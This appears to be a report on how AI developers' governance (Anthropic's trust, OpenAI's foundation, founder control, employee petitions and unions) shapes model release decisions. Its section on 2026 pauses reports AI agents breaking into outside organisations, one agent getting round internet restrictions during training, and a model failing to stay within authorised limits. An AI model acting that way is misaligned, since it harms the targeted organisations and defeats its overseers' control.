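The founders hold a far larger share of the votes than of the equity. Financial Express lists holdings that add up to about 1.7bn Class A shares, including some options, which is roughly 9% of the company, or $20bn per founder at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, but a founder could give away 98% and still help to control the Class F share.

These pledges weaken the financial motive for an early launch. In the worked example, waiting three months costs a developer 2% of its value. A founder with $20bn of shares would lose $400m, but only $80m on the fifth that she keeps, and neither sum would change how she lives. The pledges do not affect other motives. A founder who thinks that the world will be safer if Anthropic leads may be just as reluctant to wait as one who wants another $400m. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, she would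 have high enmity towards her rivals even if she did not care about money.

Founder control lasts until fewer than three of the seven founders remain for a period of 90 days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without payment after another 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust keeps its seats throughout, and once the share is taken back, Class A holders will elect the other directors. They won't be able to replace all of those directors at once, because the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in an article carried by KSL.

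### What the trust could do about a launch

The trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Trustees can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss the chief executive or stop a launch. They do not run the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit notes that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

Replacing directors would be a slow way to prevent a bad release. The trustees would have to learn about the danger, agree that it was serious, and find new directors, and the new board would have to meet before the launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model's hacking skills. The trust is therefore much more likely to influence a release through the directors it has already appointed.

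Anthropic's trust has not always filled its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May and had not been replaced, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust therefore had no majority for more than four months, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that this changed a decision, but the trustees could have avoided it by appointing one director.

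The original plan for the trust also gave it a right to advance notice of certain actions, as its designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October 2026, those actions included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, according to loops. This right may not cover an ordinary launch, which lets customers use a model without transferring a copy to them.

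Two of the directors chosen by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, where he has presumably had to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, and Liddell worked in the Trump White House. If the board required this committee's consent before any dangerous release, they could veto one within days.

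### The employees' shares

Anthropic writes on the cover of its prospectus that Class E carries votes on limited matters and no economic rights. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that by his reading employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He adds that Class E expires when Class F does, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

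If he is right, the most important thing Anthropic's employees can vote on is whether the trust keeps its power. Before the listing, this was up to investors. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

Giving employees a role makes the trust harder to remove if the employees value its independence. If the trust's directors delayed a launch and the founders wanted to remove them, staff who agreed with the delay could refuse to help. But staff could also side with the founders, particularly if the trust had delayed a lucrative model or its directors had dismissed a popular chief executive. Pagano and Volpin's theory predicts this sort of alliance.

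Tying votes to charitable pledges gives the most votes to employees who are both rich and generous. An early engineer who has pledged $50m of shares would have 500 times as many votes as a newcomer who has pledged $100,000. A safety tester who joined last month and has pledged nothing might have hardly any, although she may know more about the next model than the other two.

Still, people who have pledged their shares may be good guardians of the trust. Suppose the employees in the worked example own 10% of the company and have pledged 80% of that, so they keep 2%. They would gain only $0.08bn by releasing now, while waiting would spare them an expected loss of $0.19bn, mostly in wages and careers. They would wait even if they cared about nobody else. With a strong rival, they would wait if they gave outsiders a weight of about 8%, compared with 46% if they had pledged nothing.

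That result assumes they don't mind how much their charities receive. An employee who plans to spend the proceeds from her shares on malaria nets may want the highest possible price and believe that a delay would mean fewer lives saved. If she values a dollar for her charity as much as a dollar for herself, the pledge doesn't change the calculation. Her generosity suggests that she cares about strangers, but they may not be the strangers a model would endanger.

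The listing has also changed employees' short-term financial incentives. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal, but most existing shareholders may have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. The share price in the spring of 2027 could therefore matter more to many of Anthropic's staff than the price at any other time. That would give them a financial reason to want a successful launch shortly beforehand and to keep quiet about any problem with it.

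The listing lets an employee with $2m of shares (about 24,000 at the offer price) sue the directors on her own over how they balance the public's interests against investors'.

### OpenAI's foundation and its committee

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025. The Foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it has special rights to appoint directors. Employees also own shares but do not choose the directors.

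OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring because it began as a charity. Besides the promise that directors would consider only the mission in safety decisions, the attorneys general obtained a stronger role for the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is more power than the *Preparedness Framework* describes, so the committee, like the chief executive and the board, could have stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra.

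OpenAI's committee is better placed than Anthropic's trust to stop a particular launch, because it can block the launch without replacing anybody. But the trust is more independent of management. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, including Altman. A director on both boards may approve a launch for the company and then have to consider, on behalf of the Foundation, whether the company was right.

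The conditions could also change. A critic of the structure told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement if it made a stock-market listing difficult. OpenAI may never make such a request, but the conditions that matter most for safety are also the most likely to worry investors, and the attorneys general would probably face less public attention than they did over the original agreement.

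### Founders who control the votes

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull. Elon Musk similarly controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can outvote all other Alphabet shareholders if they vote together. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, contrasts Musk's control of SpaceX with Anthropic's group of seven.

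| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can stop a release | What employees can vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; the founders' share decides the other three | Management or the board | Limited matters through Class E; general matters if they own Class A shares |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Neither directors nor releases |
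| Meta | In effect, Zuckerberg | Management, which he leads, or the board | General matters as shareholders, though he can outvote them |
| SpaceX (xAI) | In effect, Musk | Management, which he leads, or the board | General matters as shareholders, though he can outvote them |
| Alphabet | In effect, Page and Brin | Management or the board | General matters if they own voting shares, though the founders can outvote them |

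None of the five developers gives employees a vote on releases. Anthropic is the only one whose staff can vote as employees, and they vote on the company's constitution.

Founder control lets a chief executive resist shareholders who want a faster launch as well as those who want a slower one. Musk or Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year without losing his job, but nobody could force him to delay it. Hart and Zingales saw this lack of accountability as the problem with boards that nobody can remove, and founder control through a special class of shares has the same drawback. The safety of the arrangement depends on the founder's judgment, which may change over the decades he can stay in charge.

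Founder control through multiple share classes has become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have slightly lagged. Investors are most willing to accept founder control when a company already looks exceptional, so these returns don't show that it makes companies more successful. They do suggest that AI developers will have little trouble selling shares without giving up control.

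Anthropic's founders still face commercial pressure from parties other than shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70bn of that is due within a year, while revenue in the third quarter was $17bn. Anthropic can afford a pause, as it held $132bn in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. But it can pay for the later commitments only if revenue keeps growing, so its contracts with suppliers could create pressure to launch models, just as shareholders might.

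### What shareholders have tried

Shareholders who worry about a company's conduct can propose a resolution at its annual meeting, typically asking for a report or a new policy. At founder-controlled companies, they know in advance that they will lose. If Zuckerberg votes against a proposal at Meta, it can win no more than about 40% of the vote, even if every other shareholder supports it. A proposal that won 30% would therefore have the support of about three-quarters of the other votes. It would still fail, and a director who wanted to know what other investors thought would have to exclude Zuckerberg's votes from the total.

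Shareholder proposals can also fail at companies without a controlling founder. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, asked Apple's shareholders to support a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Apple has one vote per share, and the proposal won about 37% of the vote. The federation used shares to raise questions that it could hardly have raised by bargaining over pay. But a request for a report is much easier to support than a request to delay a profitable product.

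A company can ignore shareholders' warnings for years, as Meta did on child safety. Activist shareholders repeatedly tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings, and Meta resisted. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns over children's safety. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg, including those who had asked for changes, will bear most of that cost because they own most of the company.

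The settlement undermines the idea that a founder with a large fortune in the company will always respond to a risk that threatens its value. It does not prove that the activists' proposals would have protected children, or even saved Meta money, because shareholders propose many things and people remember the warnings that came true. Legal action eventually achieved what the activists could not, but by then children had used the products for years. A similar delay would be much worse with a model that could shut down a power grid.

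### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held something back for safety reasons in 2026, under three very different systems of control.

OpenAI halted the most work. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses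 internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Earlier that year, it had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, instead of releasing it to everyone.

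Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Management announced or explained these decisions. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trust, a shareholder vote or an employee vote forced any of them. These bodies and votes may still have had influence that outsiders could not see, since a chief executive who expects a committee to reject a launch may cancel it first. But Zuckerberg delayed a model without facing such a committee, so a delay does not require a board with a public mission.

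Self-interest could explain most of the pauses. At the rate in the worked example, a two-week delay costs about $0.6bn. Shareholders of a $200bn company would accept that cost if the delay cut the chance of a ruinous accident by about 0.3 percentage points, and OpenAI's directors could easily have believed it would after the July break-in. A pause shows that a stakeholder mandate changed a decision only if shareholders would clearly have preferred to launch, and that isn't clear when the pause is short and follows an embarrassing accident.

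Publicity and law probably also played a part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had likely caused it, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter entirely private. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also looking into the leading developers, and Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate because they all came within a few weeks.

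OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of an internal safety process that worked. The company apparently acted on its own tests before the model had harmed any customer. The decision also made commercial sense, because a business would not want to buy an agent that acts outside its instructions. The delay applied to only one version, and by late October Mowshowitz was already comparing Anthropic's models with a GPT-6.2 that he expected from OpenAI. If engineers have fixed the fault by then, the process worked as it should, but if they have only made it harder for the tests to detect, the public will have gained a few months at most.

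Anthropic weakened its written rules in the same year. In February, it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board, but this did not prevent the change. The trustees may have agreed with it, since a company that always pauses alone could lose influence over the industry, and a pledge that directors expect to break is of little use.

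Requiring a developer to pause only when it has a significant lead is awkward because a rival's next launch can erase that lead. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had fallen behind in the third quarter and regained the best product with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A company could therefore be free to launch in August while behind, obliged to pause in October after taking the lead, and free to launch again by Christmas. The race model also suggests that a developer's caution can reduce the total risk even when that developer isn't ahead.

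On the day of the listing, Amodei made what sounded like a much broader commitment. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to commercial or political pressure. In September he had called on the industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

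These positions are compatible if Amodei believes that Anthropic can make each model safe without falling behind. If it can't, they conflict, and investors could cite the prospectus while safety advocates cite his speech. Anthropic did warn investors that its mission might lead it to delay or give up opportunities, which makes it harder for them to complain afterwards. It also told them it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. That choice was a real sacrifice, though a company whose customers mostly want text and code might have made it for ordinary business reasons.

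### Trustees and expertise

Mowshowitz considers the trust sound for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The trustees' careers support his point, since none of the four is known mainly for AI safety research. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. One seat was still empty in late October.

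In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company could argue that trustees need good judgment about people and institutions, because they choose directors and do not review test results. Bernanke knows a lot about how a system that everybody considers safe can fail. But the trustees still have to recognise when a director is accepting reassurances that an expert would question. They could fill the empty seat with a specialist, or hire technical advisers who report only to them.

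Critics also doubt that the trust is willing to act. Neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted. This is weak evidence, because a well-chosen board might settle such disagreements quietly, and management may never have proposed a launch that the directors considered reckless. The long vacancy on the board is more troubling, because leaving their majority incomplete for months suggests that the trustees don't expect to need it in a dispute.

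Outsiders could judge the trust better if they knew its rules. In early October, loops complained that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. These documents concern the trust's independence and contain no secrets about models, so publishing them seems unlikely to help a competitor, though companies often have good reasons to keep contracts private.

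### Other ways to represent outsiders

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its members are outsiders, including academics, journalists and former politicians, and Meta pays for it through a separate trust. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

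An AI developer could copy the independent funding and published reasoning of Meta's Oversight Board, but the board's powers would be poorly suited to release decisions. The board mostly reviews posts after somebody has complained. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but nobody could undo an attack on a power grid made with the help of a released model. The board also has little control over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and three months later the board criticised it for making the changes hastily. A similar board for AI would need to see test results before a launch and have the power to delay it.

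In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, worked with Anthropic on an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model to follow the chosen rules. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. This shows that a developer can train a working model on rules chosen by the public, at least when the rules concern questions that ordinary people can answer from experience.

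It is harder to ask the public whether to release a dangerous model, because the answer depends on confidential test results and technical judgment. But people need no expertise to decide part of the question, such as whether cutting the chance of a $1,000bn disaster by 0.8 percentage points is worth a three-month wait for a new model, as in the worked example. Independent testers would have to estimate the reduction in risk. A panel of randomly chosen people could consider several such trade-offs in advance and set a limit on the risk, which the company would apply to each model. Hart and Zingales left this choice to shareholders, but the people who might lose their electricity have a better claim to make it.

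Someone would still have to explain the risks to the panel, and if the developer chose the experts, it could strongly influence the panel's answer. An American panel would also leave out most of the people whom an American model could harm. Unless a contract or law made its decisions binding, the panel would only give advice, which the company would find easiest to follow when waiting would do it little harm.

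The two attorneys general have more power than any of these bodies because they can take OpenAI to court. They are elected, but only by voters in two states. Their power came from OpenAI's origins as a charity, so they couldn't simply demand the same conditions from Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX. People outside these companies can also try to sue, as a coalition of advocacy groups has done. Moran reports that the groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The groups don't need a board seat to sue, but a judge must accept that a risk shared by everyone gives them legal standing.

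## Collective action by employees of AI developers

Employees of the leading AI developers can't vote on a release, but since 2018 they have tried signing letters, threatening to resign together and forming a union. Their best-known campaigns were about military customers, the choice of chief executive and the speed of the whole industry. Employees didn't ask a company to delay a particular model in any of these campaigns, which are therefore only indirect evidence of how collective action affects deployment risk.

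### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in Project Maven. Employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). They also wanted a published policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

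More than 4,000 people had signed by mid-May, or about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company. About a dozen resigned, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Google could easily replace a dozen people, but one of them said they could no longer recommend that anyone join the company, which is a reason for concern at a firm that competes for scarce engineers.

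The contract was also cheap to give up. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth only $9m, although internal emails that reached the press mentioned much larger sums later on. In June she announced that Google would not renew it. According to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), the organisers told signatories that Google would not pursue similar contracts either.

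A few days later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the petitioners had wanted, because it left Google free to do other military work. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a $10bn Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

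When Google withdrew, most of the risk probably moved to other companies. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, though the loss of good engineers from Google may have slowed the project. Microsoft kept competing for the cloud contract despite its own employees' objections and won it, but the Pentagon later cancelled the award.

Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. Employees had won the pledge less than seven years earlier, but management could withdraw it without asking them.

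### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's employees had far more leverage in November 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had offered him a job and assured them it would hire them too. About 700 of the 770 employees signed.

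Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. TIME reported that Microsoft and venture capitalists had also pushed for his return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it. But investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and Microsoft's strongest threat, to hire OpenAI's staff, worked only because the staff seemed willing to leave.

The OpenAI employees who signed the letter may have been protecting their own money. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86bn, roughly three times its value earlier that year. An engineer who expected $2m from the sale would have received about $0.7m at the earlier price, if she could still find a buyer. By comparison, she had little to lose by signing the letter. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

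The employees may also have been defending the company against a board that had not explained itself. The directors gave staff no example of anything Altman had hidden. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. In 2024 Helen Toner, who had also been on the board, said that it had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Employees might have viewed the dispute differently if they had heard this at the time.

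Many employees probably had both motives, and the number of signatures doesn't show which was stronger. The 90% figure may also overstate how strongly people felt, because signing is safe once most colleagues have done so, and not signing is conspicuous. One early count suggested that some safety researchers were less enthusiastic, though it covered too few people to settle anything. Nine people who had co-written a paper on interpreting AI models still worked at OpenAI, and only five of them had signed. If the board had published its evidence on the first day and the staff had revolted anyway, the financial explanation would be much more convincing.

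Under either reading, the revolt was not about a release. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, which concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The revolt therefore affected deployment risk indirectly. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last without staff support. A board that wants to stop a launch by replacing a popular chief executive would have the same problem.

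If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would presumably have continued to build powerful models there, under ordinary shareholder control. The nonprofit would have kept its authority over a company with almost no employees.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's trust makes it harder for investors to take over the board, but a trust cannot prevent engineers from resigning.

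### Limits on military use

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human oversight. This gave employees of its competitors specific terms they could ask their own companies to match.

More than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's on the Pentagon's use of AI for surveillance. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google signed a separate open letter urging their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands. The Decoder reported these early counts in *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

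Altman told his staff that OpenAI was working on a contract with the same safety guidelines Anthropic wanted. OpenAI then signed a contract that allowed all lawful use. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

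Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for some kinds of domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. The staff may have helped bring about the apology, but how much is hard to say because customers were leaving at the same time.

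Google's staff achieved less. In April the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to around 1,000. That is about 0.5% of the parent company's roughly 190,000 employees, a tenth of the share that signed the Maven petition. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military.

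Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect these limits. Bullock also read the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block lawful government actions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

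A former employee who had resigned over Maven attributed the staff's weaker position to layoffs, which have made people more afraid for their jobs, and to managers' hope that AI can replace some engineers. The former employee added that Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. A current researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter.

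Agreeing with its staff had also become much more expensive for a company. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, but in 2026 the same label could have lost it business with every company that sells to the military.

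The contract probably increased deployment risk, because Google agreed to weaken its safeguards on request. One Google researcher said models like Gemini were still too slow and large to run on something like a drone, and he worried more about the precedent for later models. If Google had refused, the Pentagon could have used models from OpenAI or xAI, which had already accepted similar terms. Refusal would have kept the staff's own work out of military operations, but the operations might still have gone ahead.

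### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by AI developers' employees was far less confrontational. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 people published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

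The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, although Gold, in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the statement as a request to slow down. Some signatories doubted that anyone should use that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

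Willison noted on his blog that the list grew to 1,324 names within days. Andrew Trask compared the first day's signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories on the first evening | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
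| Google DeepMind | 199 (may include other Google staff) | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are poor measures of how many employees are worried. Many employees may not have heard of the statement, and Mowshowitz thinks the effort to collect signatures focused on senior staff. Anthropic's share may be highest because its staff care most about the problem, or because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders signed, so employees took little risk by signing too.

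According to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may simply have wanted privacy. But nearly a quarter stayed anonymous on a statement that their own executives backed, so a petition against those executives would probably attract many fewer names.

The signatories did not ask for any power inside their companies, and their request placed no immediate burden on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Meta declined to comment, though its chief AI scientist had signed. The statement is therefore not a test of whether employees can make a company act against its wishes. Its main value is probably that it showed many people at competing companies that the others were worried too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason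 for signing. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which no developer could risk slowing down alone. In the same week, Altman said that OpenAI might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI paused some training in August, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a better explanation for this than Altman's statement. In September, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

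Anthropic's next step is harder to reconcile with the statement. In the autumn it privately circulated a draft federal law. Under the draft, as Wiblin describes it, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary proved an imminent risk in one particular Washington court. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Wiblin sees why Anthropic would not want to give wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it, but argues that state governments could hold the power to stop a dangerous model instead.

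After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limits the states. The statement Amodei signed had committed him to supporting tools for pacing AI in general, and the draft law did contain one. The disagreement was over how difficult the tool should be to use, which the statement didn't specify. An employee who wants to influence that choice has to see the company's lobbying proposals while they are still drafts.

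### A union at Google DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's staff in London sought union recognition after deciding that petitions were not enough. One employee told The National that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had answered questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). In May 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to ask Google to recognise the union, and 98% voted yes.

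The 98% figure is a share of an existing union's members, not of all DeepMind staff. Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. The company refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's official conciliation service.

The campaign grew out of anger that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Staff also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Of these two demands, the oversight body would come closer to giving staff a say over deployment. A right to refuse would let individuals avoid work they object to, but the company could reassign that work unless many people refused at once.

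British law gives the union little help in negotiating over ethics or releases, which it could do only if Google agreed. Under the government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, an employer forced to recognise a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and consult the union about staff training. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside the scope of bargaining.

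The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December 2026, when Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two of the union's supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. About 1,200 people will be able to vote, and recognition needs only a majority of those who do, so if 600 take part, 301 could win it for everyone. One supporter told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees were also interested in organising, partly because they worried about corporate governance that concentrates power. This is second-hand, and Steinhorn does not report that anyone at Anthropic has started a union.

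A recognised union might matter more for its ability to organise a strike than for what it can negotiate. The employee who spoke to The National suggested a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving Gemini. DeepMind's researchers are difficult to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company has avoided layoffs for years because it worries about losing people. If a few hundred researchers stopped work together, they could delay the next model. That could give them more leverage than Google's staff had in the dispute over the Pentagon contract, when a thousand signatures from a workforce of 190,000 put very little pressure on the company.

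A delay would not necessarily make that model safer. If the people who test safeguards joined the strike and management launched anyway, the public would be worse off. A union that cared about deployment risk would need to keep safety staff at work, or make completing the tests a condition of its members' return.

Elsewhere in Google's British business, the Prospect union won the right to meet and recruit staff in November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it signed to comply with new employment law. Access lets a union recruit members but does not oblige the company to bargain with it.

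DeepMind's staff won a quicker concession over their contracts. In October two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work revealed that their contracts banned them from criticising the company for life. Dozens of employees protested in an internal discussion, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Nine days after the revelation, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google then removed the lifelong ban from new contracts, though it did not immediately change existing ones.

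### Whether companies give in because they fear losing staff

Wiblin thinks AI developers respond to criticism partly because they fear losing staff and partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing. The fear of losing staff should be strongest when many employees threaten to leave, but how much a developer would lose by agreeing to their demands also seems to matter a great deal.

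| Campaign | Employees involved | Cost of agreeing | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5%, with a dozen resignations | One small contract, and possibly larger ones later | Agreed, then dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | About 90%, threatening to leave | The directors' seats and authority | Agreed within five days |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | About 0.5% | A major customer, and perhaps government retaliation | Refused |
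| DeepMind's ban on criticism, 2026 | Dozens | Very little | Partly agreed within two weeks |

Among these cases, fear of losing staff was clearly decisive only in the OpenAI crisis. At Google in 2018, executives may have worried more about future recruits, or some may have agreed with the petitioners. In the dispute over contracts, a few dozen people got most of what they wanted because Google gave up almost nothing by agreeing.

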